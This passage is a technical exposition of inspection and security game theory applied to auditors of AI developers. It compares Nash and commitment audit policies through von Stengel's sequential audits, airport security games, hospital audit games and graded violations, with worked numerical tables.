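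The developer violates in January about 9 percent of the time without commitment and never with it. Over the whole year, the benefit of commitment is less clear. Commitment lowers the probability that the developer violates at some point from about 97 percent to 55 percent, but it also lowers the probability that the auditor catches a violation from about 21 percent to zero.

Changing the number of audits shows how much commitment is worth.

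| Audits in 12 months | Audit probability in January | Auditor's payoff, Nash | Auditor's payoff, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.96 | −0.85 |
| 3 | 0.22 | −0.87 | −0.55 |
| 6 | 0.41 | −0.74 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.55 | −0.003 |

Without commitment, the auditor needs ten audits to match its payoff from three audits with commitment. This comparison depends on a, the auditor's loss from a caught violation. With three audits, the Nash payoff is close to −0.75 if a is almost zero and about −0.97 if a is 0.9. The commitment payoff is −0.55 in both cases because there are no caught violations under commitment.

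The auditor gains little by committing only in the first period. Von Stengel also considers this case, which he calls "not a very natural game", with the auditor playing as in the Nash equilibrium afterwards. With twelve months and three audits, committing in January alone raises the auditor's payoff from −0.869 to −0.867. The developer complies in January but goes back to mixing in February, so almost all the gain from a year-long commitment comes from the later months.

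An auditor free to revise its plan would skip the January audit, as in the single-audit game. If the developer is sure to comply in January, skipping the audit leaves three audits for the remaining eleven months, which is worth −0.52 to the auditor under commitment, while auditing leaves only two, worth −0.67.

A harsher penalty again helps the auditor only under commitment. If b rises from 1 to 10, the auditor's Nash payoff and the Nash violation rate in January stay the same. With commitment, the auditor needs to audit with a probability of only about 9 percent in January, so it uses up its audits more slowly. The chance that the developer violates during the year then falls from 55 percent to about 5 percent.

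### Violations the auditor never sees

Solving the game backwards assumes that after each period both sides know how many violations are still to come. But an auditor that did not audit in January does not know what the developer did that month, so it no longer knows which of the shorter games it is playing. One would expect this to make the solution invalid.

The auditor can choose the right audit probability without knowing k or the rewards, because s(n, m) contains neither. The probability depends only on the periods left, the audits left and the penalty factor b, all of which the auditor knows. If the developer in the twelve-month example meant to violate as often as it could, with each violation worth 1, the auditor would still audit in January with probability 67/299. Only the payoffs would change, to −2.61 without commitment and −1.66 with it.

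Dresher had solved the two extreme cases, in which the developer intends a single violation or violates as often as possible. In both, it is fairly easy to see why the auditor loses nothing by not knowing whether a violation has already succeeded. If the developer's only violation has succeeded, there is nothing left to catch, so the auditor may as well act as if it were still to come. A developer that violates whenever it can will continue to do so whether or not it used the last opportunity. According to von Stengel, Dresher never computed the audit probabilities, or he would most likely have noticed that they are the same in both cases. Von Stengel proves that they are also the same in the cases in between, but says he found no intuitive reason for this. Ferguson and Melolidakis single out the fact that the audit probabilities do not depend on the number of intended violations as a very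 interesting feature of his solution.

Von Stengel's Theorem 2 shows that, when the rewards are positive and both sides mix, the audit probability is independent of past violations if and only if the penalty for each violation is b times its reward, with the same b for every violation. His motivating example is the theft of nuclear material, where the theft that completes a bomb is worth far more than earlier thefts.

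Suppose a first theft is worth 1, a second is worth 4, and the penalty is 1 for either. With two periods and one audit left, the auditor should audit with probability 1/(2 + penalty/reward). This is 1/3 before the first theft and 4/9 after it, because the second theft is worth more. An auditor that doesn't know whether the first theft has happened can't tell which probability to use. If the penalty for the second theft is 4 instead of 1, the probability is 1/3 in both cases.

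A flat fine violates this condition, and so does a legal cap on fines once the stakes are high enough. In the model, the penalty can scale with a reward that the auditor cannot observe. Von Stengel argues that the developer knows what is at stake, which is enough because the audit probability has to make the developer indifferent.

The developer's conduct is less tightly determined when the auditor can't see whether unaudited periods contained violations. In von Stengel's zero-sum example with three periods, one audit, two intended violations and b = 1, the developer violates in period 1 with probability 5/12. If there was no audit in period 1, the auditor must expect a violation in period 2 with probability 1/3, but the developer can arrange this in different ways. It can violate in period 2 with probability 4/7 if it complied in period 1 and never if it violated, or with probability 4/5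 if it violated in period 1 and never if it complied. The auditor can't tell these strategies apart and does equally well against both, so even without commitment, the same audit policy and payoffs are compatible with different patterns of violation.

### When the audits run out

Commitment makes the auditor's audit probabilities credible but gives it no more audits. The developer observes each audit, and after the third it knows there will be no more that year. The auditor then has no audit probability left to commit to, and the developer can violate without risking an audit. While audits remain, the developer is indifferent between violating now and waiting for them to run out, and under commitment it waits.

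The 55 percent in the twelve-month example is the chance that the auditor's third audit comes before December. Von Stengel notes that an auditor with only one audit is equally likely to use it in any period but the last, and 1 + b times as likely to use it in the last. Multiplying the monthly probabilities gives a similar rule for three audits. With b = 1, each of the 165 possible schedules that leave December free has probability 1/299. A schedule that includes December has probability 2/299 if November is free, 4/299 if it includes November but not October, and 8/299 if it includes all three months. The auditor makes late audits more likely so that the threat of an audit lasts, but if they were too likely, the developer would violate early.

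How quickly an auditor should use its audits also depends on whether the game continues after it catches a violation. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a game that does continue, in which a firm has 20 truckloads of toxic waste and 20 days to dump them in a river. Legal disposal costs 1/2 per load, while dumping costs 1 if the inspector is watching and nothing otherwise. An inspector with a single audit should use it on the first day with probability 1/2. Compared with legal disposal, the firm gains 1/2 from a load it dumps unseen and loses 1/2 from one the inspector catches, so b = 1. With the same stakes, von Stengel's formula gives a first-day audit probability of only 1/21. In von Stengel's game, a developer caught on the first day also loses the chance to commit any later violations, so a much lower audit probability is enough to make it hesitate.

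Avenhaus and Okada's model of announced inspections avoids this problem. The auditor announces a complete test procedure and applies it to data from every stage. The developer decides before the start whether to violate at all, and neither side can adjust later. Under some further assumptions, the developer then complies. The auditor may raise false alarms or miss a violation, but the developer can't wait for it to run out of tests.

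Hiding the audits can also stop the developer from waiting. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish on-site inspections, which the inspected party sees, from instrumental or remote surveillance, which it may not see. For two periods and one audit, they calculate how much the developer gains by seeing whether the audit has already happened. With the payoffs used here, its payoff rises from 0 to 1/3. Hidden audits also work over a year if there are enough of them. If the auditor secretly draws six months out of twelve, each month is audited with probability 1/2. A violation is then worth nothing to the developer, so it complies throughout. With six visible audits, it violates in 18 percent of years.

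With only three audits, however, the auditor does worse by keeping them secret. Under secrecy, each month has an audit probability of 1/4, and the developer expects to gain 0.5 from violating. It would learn nothing by waiting, so it always violates, and the auditor gets about −0.88. With visible audits and commitment, the auditor gets −0.55, because the developer waits in the hope of seeing the third audit, and in 45 percent of years that audit doesn't come until December.

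Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspections, using a public randomising device. An auditor that tossed a fair coin every month to decide whether to audit would also need six audits a year on average. The developer would learn nothing about the next audit from watching past ones, so it would comply all year. However, the auditor would need enough staff for busy years, since the tosses would require nine or more audits in about 7 percent of years.

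## Airport checkpoints: many possible violations and few auditors

The auditors in the earlier games had one rule to check and had to decide whether or when to check it. Airport police also have to decide where to check. At Los Angeles International Airport, they can set up checkpoints on the roads to particular terminals and send bomb-sniffing dogs into the terminals, but they can't cover every road and terminal at once. A program called ARMOR helps them randomise their choices. A similar program, IRIS, helps the US Federal Air Marshals Service choose which flights carry armed marshals. Both programs compute Stackelberg strategies, assuming that before attackers strike, they study the security measures and learn how likely each target is to be protected.

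An attacker may not know the odds the police have chosen, because surveillance is costly, undercover officers are hard to spot, and the attacker may have no insider to ask. In that case a Nash equilibrium describes the situation better, but the police can't be sure whether the attacker knows the odds. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that for a large class of games this uncertainty should not change what the police do, because the best odds to commit to are also Nash equilibrium odds.

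### The security game

Both programs use a model called a security game. The police correspond to the auditor, the attacker to the developer, and each terminal or flight to a system in which the developer could commit a violation. The developer chooses one system in which to commit a single violation. The auditor chooses which systems to cover with a fixed number of audits.

Each system has four payoffs, one to each side if the auditor covers a violation there and one to each side if it doesn't. Covering the system where the violation happens always helps the auditor and hurts the developer, and auditing other systems has no effect on either side's payoff. The payoffs can otherwise take any values, so the two sides may disagree about which systems matter most.

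One of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples has three systems and one audit.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor, violation covered | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Auditor, violation not covered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer, violation covered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer, violation not covered | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The developer gains equally from a violation in any of the three systems, so it prefers the one the auditor is least likely to cover. The auditor's minimax strategy is therefore to cover each with probability 1/3, which limits the developer's expected payoff to 2/3.

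Spreading the audit evenly is also the auditor's only Nash strategy. The auditor is willing to do this only if a little more coverage is worth the same in every system, where its worth is the probability of a violation there times the auditor's gain from catching it. The developer must therefore violate in systems 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and the auditor's expected payoff is 6/11, or about 0.55.

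The auditor's best commitment is the same even split. The developer is then indifferent between the systems, so under the tie rule it violates in system 3, where catching a violation is worth most to the auditor. The auditor gets 1/3 × 3 = 1, nearly double its payoff without commitment, because the developer behaves differently even though the audit policy is the same.

### Nash strategies are minimax strategies

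To prove that the auditor's Nash policy is always a minimax policy, Korzhyk and colleagues compare the security game with a zero-sum game that keeps the developer's payoffs and sets each of the auditor's to the negative of the developer's. In the three-system example, the auditor in the zero-sum game would get −1 from any missed violation and 0 from any caught one, and in equilibrium the developer would violate in each system with probability 1/3.

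The developer's equilibrium violation probabilities differ between the two games, but one set can be converted into the other. Suppose the developer violates in system i with probability aᵢ in one game. Let Dᵢ be how much the auditor gains by catching a violation there, and Lᵢ how much the developer loses by getting caught. Multiplying each aᵢ by Dᵢ/Lᵢ and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the probabilities in the other game. In the example, 6/11 × 1, 3/11 × 2 and 2/11 × 3 are all equal, so each system gets a probability of 1/3.

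If the auditor switches from coverage c to coverage c′, its payoff in the original game changes by the sum of aᵢ(c′ᵢ − cᵢ)Dᵢ over all systems. In the matching game, with the reweighted probabilities a′ᵢ, the change is the sum of a′ᵢ(c′ᵢ − cᵢ)Lᵢ. Since a′ᵢLᵢ is proportional to aᵢDᵢ, a switch that helps the auditor in one game helps it in the other. The developer has the same payoffs in both games and violates in the same set of systems after the reweighting, so its conduct is a best response in both games or in neither. Each equilibrium of one game therefore corresponds to an equilibrium of the other with the same audit policy.

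Some properties of zero-sum games now hold here too. The auditor's Nash strategies are exactly its minimax strategies (Theorem 3.4), the Nash equilibria are interchangeable (Theorem 3.5), and the developer gets the same payoff in all of them (Theorem 3.6). The auditor's Nash strategies depend only on the developer's payoffs, as the audit rate did in the single-audit game.

Security games can be far from zero-sum. If a developer moves its violation from a heavily audited, sensitive system to an unaudited one of little importance, both sides may be better off.

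The auditor's payoff, unlike the developer's, can vary between equilibria. In another of Korzhyk and colleagues' games, the auditor always covers the first of two systems, and the developer is indifferent between them. If the developer always violates in the first system, the auditor gets 1. If it violates there only two-thirds of the time, the auditor gets 2/3. Both are equilibria, so interchangeability doesn't guarantee the auditor the higher payoff.

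The minimax policy minimizes the developer's maximum payoff, which is the same as protecting the auditor against the worst possible conduct only when one side's loss is the other's gain. In the three-system game, an auditor that wanted that protection would cover the systems with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and its payoff would be 6/11 wherever the violation happened.

### When the best commitment is also a Nash strategy

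Theorem 3.8, which covers commitment, requires only that an auditor able to cover a group of systems with one audit can also cover any part of that group. Korzhyk and colleagues call this condition SSAS, for "subsets of schedules are schedules". The Los Angeles checkpoints satisfy it because each covers a single target.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the auditor's best commitment is not a minimax policy, so that the developer gets more than the minimax value from its favourite systems. The auditor could instead start from a minimax policy, under which no system gives the developer more than that value, and reduce its coverage of those same favourites until each gives the developer slightly more than the minimax value. The developer again prefers these systems, but the auditor now covers each of them more than it did under the supposed best commitment. The auditor therefore gets a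 higher payoff, so the first policy can't have been the best.

The step that reduces coverage requires the condition, because the auditor must be able to cover one system less without covering its neighbours less. When the condition holds, every Stackelberg policy is a minimax policy and therefore a Nash policy. An auditor unsure whether the developer can see the odds can therefore commit to the Stackelberg policy, which is still a best response if the developer can't see them and plays its equilibrium strategy.

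When every audit can cover any one system, as at Los Angeles, there is just one such policy, except in the unusual case where covering some system with certainty would leave the developer with exactly the minimax value (Theorem 3.10). The policy covers each tempting system just enough to lower the developer's payoff there to the minimax value, and does not cover the others. If the exception does not apply and no uncovered system gives the developer exactly the minimax value, the developer's Nash strategy is also unique (Theorem 3.11). The developer then violates in each tempting system with a probability inversely proportional to the auditor's gain from catching the violation there.

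### A visit that must cover two systems

Air marshals don't satisfy the condition, because a marshal who flies out to a city has to fly back and can't protect only one leg. AI audits can have the same problem. Suppose a developer runs two systems at each of two sites, and an auditor who visits a site has to examine both systems there. Korzhyk and colleagues' example has this structure, with one visit available.

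| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor, covered | 10 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Auditor, not covered | 9 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer, covered | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer, not covered | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Systems 1 and 2 share the first site. The developer has to violate somewhere, so only differences between the auditor's payoffs matter. The 10 the auditor gets from a violation in system 1 therefore doesn't mean that it benefits from the violation. Subtracting 10 from all the auditor's payoffs would change nobody's choices. The auditor would then lose at most 1 from a violation in system 1, and 12 or 13 from one in system 2. System 1 might be an internal tool and system 2 a public product.

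The developer never violates in system 3 or 4, because it gains at most 1 there and at least 2 in system 1. Without commitment, the auditor therefore has no reason to visit the second site and always visits the first. The developer expects this and violates in system 2, where it gets 3, rather than in system 1, where it would get 2. The auditor gets −2.

With commitment, the auditor visits the first site less often. If it goes there with probability x, the developer gets 5 − 3x from a violation in system 1 and 4 − x from one in system 2, so it chooses system 1 as long as x is at most 1/2. The auditor commits to x = 1/2, visits the second site the rest of the time, and gets 9.5. Half its visits go to a site where it knows it will find nothing. These visits are useful because a visit to the first site lowers the developer's payoff by 3 for a violation in system 1 but only by 1 for a violation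 in system 2, which pushes the developer towards system 2, the more harmful choice.

Suppose the auditor can skip a system during a visit, so that the condition holds. Its best commitment is to visit the first site every time, always examine system 2, and examine system 1 with probability 2/3. The developer then gets 3 from violating in either system. It chooses system 1, which gives the auditor about 9.67. By Theorem 3.8, this is also a Nash policy. But the auditor's Nash payoff is still −2, more than 11 lower, because the developer has to choose system 2 in equilibrium. If it chose system 1, the auditor would stop skipping that system.

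The permission to skip also has to be credible. Korzhyk and colleagues note that a marshal could in principle fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but the marshal would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe that commitment. Likewise, an examiner at the first site would have to ignore system 1 a third of the time while knowing the violation was there.

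### Violations in several systems at once

The second failure arises when the developer can commit violations in more than one system, even if the auditor can cover each system separately. In Korzhyk and colleagues' example, the auditor again has one audit.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor, covered | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Auditor, not covered | −11 | −3 | −3 |
| Developer, covered | 1 | 0 | 0 |
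| Developer, not covered | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A violation in system 1 is disastrous, and an audit barely reduces the harm. An audit of system 2 or 3 prevents all the harm from a violation in that system.

If the developer violates in one system, the auditor covers systems 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 in both the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria. If the developer violates in two, these probabilities are still the auditor's best commitment. The developer then avoids system 1 and violates in the other two, and the auditor gets −5. Without commitment, the auditor never covers system 1 and covers systems 2 and 3 with probability 1/2 each. The developer always violates in system 1 and in one of the others at random, and the auditor gets −12.5.

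Covering system 1 is valuable because it deters the developer from violating there. An auditor that hasn't committed can't count that benefit, since the developer's conduct doesn't respond to what the auditor does. It considers only that catching a violation saves 1 in system 1 and 3 in system 2 or 3. With two violations, at least one of systems 2 and 3 has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing a violation, so covering that system saves at least 1.5 on average, while covering system 1 saves at most 1.

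The same temptation exists with a single violation, but the developer's conduct can offset it. The developer violates in system 1 with probability 3/5 and in each of the others with probability 1/5, so an audit saves 3/5 on average whichever system it covers. To keep that balance with two violations, the developer would have to double these probabilities, which is impossible because 3/5 would become 6/5. Korzhyk and colleagues give a condition for when this problem does not arise. If a policy is the best commitment for both one violation and several, and the developer's single-violation probabilities can be multiplied by the number of violations without any exceeding 1, the policy is also a Nash policy in the larger game. Three identical systems meet the condition on probabilities with two violations, because each probability rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

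Allowing several violations also changes which equilibrium is easier to compute. In ordinary two-player games, efficient methods exist for finding Stackelberg strategies, but none is known for Nash equilibria. *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) shows that Stackelberg strategies are NP-hard to compute when the attacker hits several targets, so no known method handles all large cases in reasonable time. *Additive Security Games* (2022) credits the same paper with the first efficient method for finding Nash equilibria in these games. Both results assume that the payoffs from separate violations add up.

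A similar reversal seems to occur when the auditor doesn't know which type of developer it faces. Conitzer's *Open problem* (2026) reports that Stackelberg strategies are NP-hard to compute in this case too, while an algorithm for Nash equilibria seems fast but hasn't been proved to always be fast. Conitzer cautiously adds that the equilibria appear to be interchangeable in games without accidental ties, citing a 2026 manuscript whose listed author is an AI model, ChatGPT-6 Astra.

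### How often the policies differ

Counterexamples show that the two policies can differ. To estimate how often they do, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each combination of settings, with ten systems in each game. They drew whole-number payoffs from −10 to 10, with coverage always helping the auditor and hurting the developer. They varied the number of audits, the number of violations (one to three), the number of systems each audit covers together (one to three), and the number of such bundles of systems the auditor could choose from. For each game, they computed a Stackelberg policy and checked whether any conduct by the developer would make it part of a Nash equilibrium.

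With one violation and no bundling, the Stackelberg policy was always a Nash policy, as the theorem requires. With one violation and bundles of two or three systems, fewer than 6 percent of games were exceptions, and the exceptions disappeared as the number of available bundles grew. This is encouraging for air marshals, who can choose among many short tours. With two or three violations, exceptions were much more common across a wide range of settings. There would be none if the developer violated in every system, because it would then have no choice for the auditor to influence.

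The 6 percent figure is the share of games in which the policies differ, and it doesn't measure how much the auditor loses by using the wrong one. Payoffs drawn independently at random may also represent real audits poorly, because the systems at one site are likely to have related risks. An auditor with only two possible visits, as in the two-site example, has far less flexibility than one with many overlapping bundles.

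### When the auditor cannot break the tie

Stackelberg policies in security games usually leave the developer indifferent between several systems, so the outcome depends heavily on the rule for breaking ties. The usual defence of this rule holds in the two-site example, where the developer strictly prefers system 1 if the auditor visits the first site slightly less than half the time.

It can fail when a single audit visit covers a fixed group of systems. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four systems and one visit, which covers either systems 1, 2 and 3 together or system 4 alone.

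| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor, covered | 1 | 100 | 2 | 30 |
| Auditor, not covered | −1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Developer, covered | −1 | −2 | −3 | −8 |
| Developer, not covered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If the auditor makes each visit with probability 1/2, the developer gets 0 from each of the first three systems and −2 from the fourth. Under the tie rule it violates in system 2, and the auditor gets 50. But no change in the odds makes system 2 strictly best for the developer. If the auditor visits the first group a little less often, system 3 becomes the best choice, because the developer has the most to gain there. If the auditor visits the group a little more often, system 1 becomes better than the other two, because the developer has the least to lose there. In both cases the auditor gets about 0.

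The auditor can do better by giving up on system 2. If it visits the first group with probability 9/14 and system 4 with probability 5/14, the developer is indifferent between systems 1 and 4. If the auditor covers system 4 very slightly less, the developer prefers system 4, and the auditor gets almost 8.8. Guo and colleagues call this kind of policy an inducible Stackelberg equilibrium. It gives the auditor the highest payoff it can secure without relying on the developer's goodwill, and it takes about as long to compute as the standard solution.

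The tie rule causes almost no trouble if the auditor may cover any part of a bundle, because the auditor can then lower the coverage of the one system it wants the developer to choose and leave the rest unchanged. Guo and colleagues prove that the standard solution is safe in this case, provided that it gives the chosen system some coverage. Being able to cover any part of a bundle is also the condition that makes Stackelberg policies Nash policies.

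Guo and colleagues also measured the problem in random games with large bundles. In ten settings with 400 to 800 systems and three or five audits, the standard solution overstated the payoff the auditor could secure in 18 to 38 percent of games, but a different policy would have secured more in only 4 to 14 percent. In many of the affected games, the policy was therefore still the best available and only the predicted payoff was wrong. An auditor that relies on an overstated payoff may still buy too few audits. Each setting had only 50 games, so the individual percentages are rough.

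*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) takes a more pessimistic approach and drops the tie rule. It studies audits of people who claim benefits or credit. In its model, the auditor commits to an audit probability for each kind of claim, and the claimants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor.

In one example, half the claimants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An audit costs 1, and a false claim to the higher payment brings a penalty of 4 if the auditor checks it. If the audit probability is p, someone who qualifies for 1 gets 2 − 4p from a false claim, which equals the truthful payment of 1 when p = 1/4. Just above this threshold, everyone tells the truth and the auditor's payoff is almost 15/8. At exactly 1/4, those who qualify for 1 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. In the worst case they all lie,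 and the auditor's payoff is 1/4.

As in the single-audit game with a developer that violates when indifferent, no audit rate is exactly optimal, but the auditor can get as close to 15/8 as it likes. Das and colleagues prove that an auditor planning for the worst equilibrium does essentially as well as one planning for the best, provided that penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments. The guarantee doesn't cover penalties that rise faster.

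### Costly audits and the option to comply

In Das and colleagues' model, unlike in security games, people can tell the truth and audits cost money. The developer in a security game can choose where to violate but not whether to. That restriction makes sense for airport planners who assume an attack will come. It suits AI developers less well, since most of them would presumably comply if they had nothing to gain from violations.

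Leaving out the option to comply can matter a good deal. Under the policy that Guo and colleagues recommend in their four-system example, the developer loses 2/7 even from its best violation. A developer that could comply would therefore do so, and the auditor would not need to choose which system to steer it towards. In the two-site example, the option to comply would change nothing, because the developer gains from a violation even when caught.

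We can see the effect of each omission by changing the three-system game so that a caught developer gets −3 instead of 0, and the developer can also comply, which gives both sides 0. The auditor's payoffs themselves now matter, as well as the differences between them, so we set its payoff to −4 for a missed violation in any system and to −3, −2 and −1 for a caught violation in systems 1, 2 and 3. Catching a violation still improves the auditor's payoff by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the system.

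A violation in a system with coverage c gives the developer 1 − 4c, so the deterrence threshold is 1/4 in each system. Deterring violations in all three systems takes 3/4 of an audit, and the auditor has one. When audits are free, the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria have the same auditor policies, and in both the developer complies and the auditor gets 0. With five such systems, one audit would be too few to deter the developer, so it would always violate and the game would again be an ordinary security game. In both cases, every Stackelberg policy is still a Nash policy.

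Audit costs are a bigger problem for the reweighting argument. Security games take the number of audits as given, an assumption that Bhattacharya (2011), in *Approximation Algorithm for Security Games with Costly Resources*, attributes to existing work in general. The reweighting argument depends on this assumption because it requires that an audit affect the auditor's payoff only where there is a violation. If each audit costs money, auditing a system with no violation lowers the auditor's payoff. The next table gives the results for the modified three-system game, including the audit probability for each system.

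| Cost of an audit | Solution | Audit probability | Violation probability | Auditor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Nash | 1/4 | 0.55 | −2.2 |
| 0.3 | Commitment | 1/4 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 0.8 | Nash | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| 0.8 | Commitment | 1/4 | 0 | −0.6 |

At an audit cost of 0.3, the outcome resembles that of the single costly audit. The auditor's policy is the same under both equilibrium concepts, but the developer complies fully only if the auditor commits to it. At a cost of 0.8, the policies differ as well. Without commitment, the auditor stops auditing altogether, because the developer can spread its violations so thinly across the three systems that auditing any one of them isn't worth the cost. This happens at any cost above 6/11, even though a violation is certain and the auditor loses 4 for each one it misses. The threshold falls as the number of systems the developer can choose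 from increases.

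## Penalties and violations that come in degrees

In most of the games so far, the auditor chose only where or how often to audit, the penalty was fixed outside the game, and the developer either broke a rule or didn't. If the auditor also chooses the penalty and imposing it lowers the auditor's own payoff, or if the developer chooses how serious a violation to commit, the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria usually lead to different audit policies.

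### An auditor that pays for punishment

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The hospital corresponds to the auditor, and an employee tempted to look at records without good reason corresponds to the developer. Such violations damage the hospital's reputation and oblige it to notify patients. The employee chooses one of several targets for a violation, and the hospital can audit one target. An outsider, such as a journalist or a government agency, discovers any violation the hospital misses, which hurts the hospital more than if it had found the violation first.

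Up to this point the model is a security game with one audit, like the airport checkpoints. The new element is a punishment level x, which the hospital chooses and which an employee suffers only if caught. The hospital pays a × x for it, where a is a positive constant, whether or not it catches anyone. Blocki and colleagues have in mind a fearful workplace in which people get less done. If the hospital audits the employee's target with probability p, the payoffs are:

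- Hospital: p × (its payoff if it audits the target) + (1 − p) × (its payoff if it doesn't) − ax
- Employee: p × (the payoff if audited − x) + (1 − p) × (the payoff if not audited)

A hospital that doesn't commit to a punishment level x in advance takes the employee's conduct as given. Punishment then only lowers its payoff, by ax, so it sets x to zero in every Nash equilibrium. A hospital that does commit also takes into account the violations that punishment deters or diverts to less harmful targets, so it may do better with a positive x. With x at zero, the game is an ordinary security game, in which the best commitment is also a Nash policy. The Nash and Stackelberg equilibria therefore agree on the whole policy only if a hospital that commits also does best with x at zero.

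The Nash and Stackelberg equilibria can have the same audit probabilities but different penalties. Suppose a developer has four systems and the auditor has one free audit. If a violation is missed, the developer gains 2 and the auditor loses 10. If it is caught, the developer loses 3 + x, where x is an extra penalty set by the auditor, and the auditor loses 3. The auditor also loses 0.02 for each unit of x. In both equilibria, the auditor covers each system with probability 1/4. Without commitment, the auditor sets no extra penalty, so the developer gains 0.75 on average from a violation and always commits one, which leaves the auditor with −8.25. If the auditor commits to x = 3, the developer's average gain falls to zero. The developer then complies, and the auditor loses 0.06.

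The result doesn't depend on the hospital bearing the cost of punishment in advance. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up that models several auditors, allows for an additional cost that arises only when the hospital punishes someone, such as the effort of replacing a fired employee. If this were the only cost, a hospital that deterred every violation would never incur it, so it could threaten the harshest punishment allowed. But a hospital free to change its mind would still rather not punish an employee it had caught.

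Fines work differently because the auditor receives them. Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties can only help the auditor in their model of benefit claims, where the auditor collects the penalties. Their examples include Virginia's charge for evading a toll, which is the unpaid toll plus up to $100. An auditor that collects the fine has no reason to waive it after catching a violation. The conflict between the two concepts therefore comes from punishments that the auditor would rather not impose, such as suspending an employee or, in the AI case, withdrawing a product that the public relies on.

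### An extra penalty in the running example

In the running example of the single costly audit, the developer gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 3 from a caught one. Suppose the auditor can add x to that loss by paying 0.02 per unit in advance. The deterrence threshold falls from 0.4 to 2/(5 + x). An auditor that commits to both the penalty and the audit rate deters the developer, and its payoff is

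−2/(5 + x) − 0.02x.

The first term is the cost of audits and the second is the cost of the penalty. One more unit of penalty saves 2/(5 + x)² in audits, which is 0.08 at x = 0, four times the unit's cost of 0.02. The saving shrinks as x rises and equals the cost when (5 + x)² = 100, so the best penalty is x = 5. The auditor then audits with probability 0.2 and gets a payoff of −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3.

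Without commitment, x is zero and the auditor audits with probability 0.4. The next table also covers an auditor that commits to an audit rate but not to a penalty, and one that must bear the cost of a penalty of 5 but can still choose its audits.

| | Nothing bound | Only audit rate bound | Only penalty bound, at 5 | Both bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra penalty | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Audit probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
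| Violation probability | 1/7 | 0 | 1/7 | 0 |
| Auditor's payoff | −1.43 | −0.4 | −1.53 | −0.3 |

The auditor does worse by committing only to a penalty than by committing to nothing. By Tsebelis's penalty paradox, the harsher penalty doesn't reduce violations, so it only lowers the auditor's payoff by 0.1. A legislature would make the same mistake if it required an expensive sanction but left the audit rate to the auditor.

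The difference in audit rates disappears if penalties cost 0.08 or more per unit. Even the first unit then costs at least as much as it saves, so a bound auditor also sets x to zero and audits with probability 0.4.

### The case for a public policy

Blocki and colleagues use the Stackelberg equilibrium partly because it leaves the hospital better off than a Nash equilibrium and makes the employee's response easier to predict. They also cite the computer security principle of avoiding "security through obscurity". Cryptographers publish their algorithms, which are supposed to protect messages even when attackers know how they work. Similarly, an audit policy should work even when employees know it.

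The principle is a good reason to judge an audit policy by how it performs once people learn it. It still allows surprise audits, because the list of audits can stay secret, as a cryptographic key does.

However, a published punishment deters only if the hospital will impose it, perhaps on a surgeon it can hardly replace, whereas an encryption algorithm works the same way whatever its designer later prefers. Blocki and colleagues assume a fixed punishment level because the level has to reflect a consistent policy. Their model depends heavily on that assumption, since a hospital that could quietly drop the punishment would do so.

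Commitment also makes the auditor's problem harder to solve. A hospital that commits has to choose the audit odds and the punishment x together, and their effects on the employee multiply, whereas a hospital that doesn't commit already knows that x is zero and has to find only the odds. The committed hospital's payoff can rise, fall and rise again as x increases, so a simple search may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Blocki and colleagues give an efficient method that gets as close to the best policy as desired. Their 2014 follow-up extends the approach to auditors who are allowed to check only some targets, such as managers who audit only their own staff.

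### A test for graded violations

A developer can often choose the size of a violation. It may skip one safety test or all of them, or remove most of a person's data from a model instead of all of it. Suppose the auditor chooses an audit intensity x and the developer chooses a violation size y. Let U(x, y) be the auditor's payoff and r(x) the developer's best response to x.

An auditor that isn't bound treats y as given and raises x until a little more auditing no longer pays, which is where ∂U/∂x = 0. An auditor that commits knows that y will follow x along r(x). A small increase in x therefore changes its payoff at the rate

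∂U/∂x + ∂U/∂y × r′(x).

The first term is zero at the Nash equilibrium, so the Nash policy can be the best commitment only if the second term is also zero. This happens if the developer wouldn't respond to a small change in auditing, or if its response wouldn't matter to the auditor.

The sign of the second term shows whether commitment increases or decreases auditing. Usually, more auditing makes violations smaller and the auditor prefers smaller violations, so the term is positive and an auditor that can commit audits more than one that can't. If the auditor gains from slightly larger violations, for example because it keeps the fines, it commits to auditing less.

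The test applies only when payoffs change smoothly and the auditor can adjust its choice slightly in either direction. It doesn't apply to the single costly audit, where the developer's response jumps at the deterrence threshold, or to an auditor that already spends its whole budget in one place and so can't add more there.

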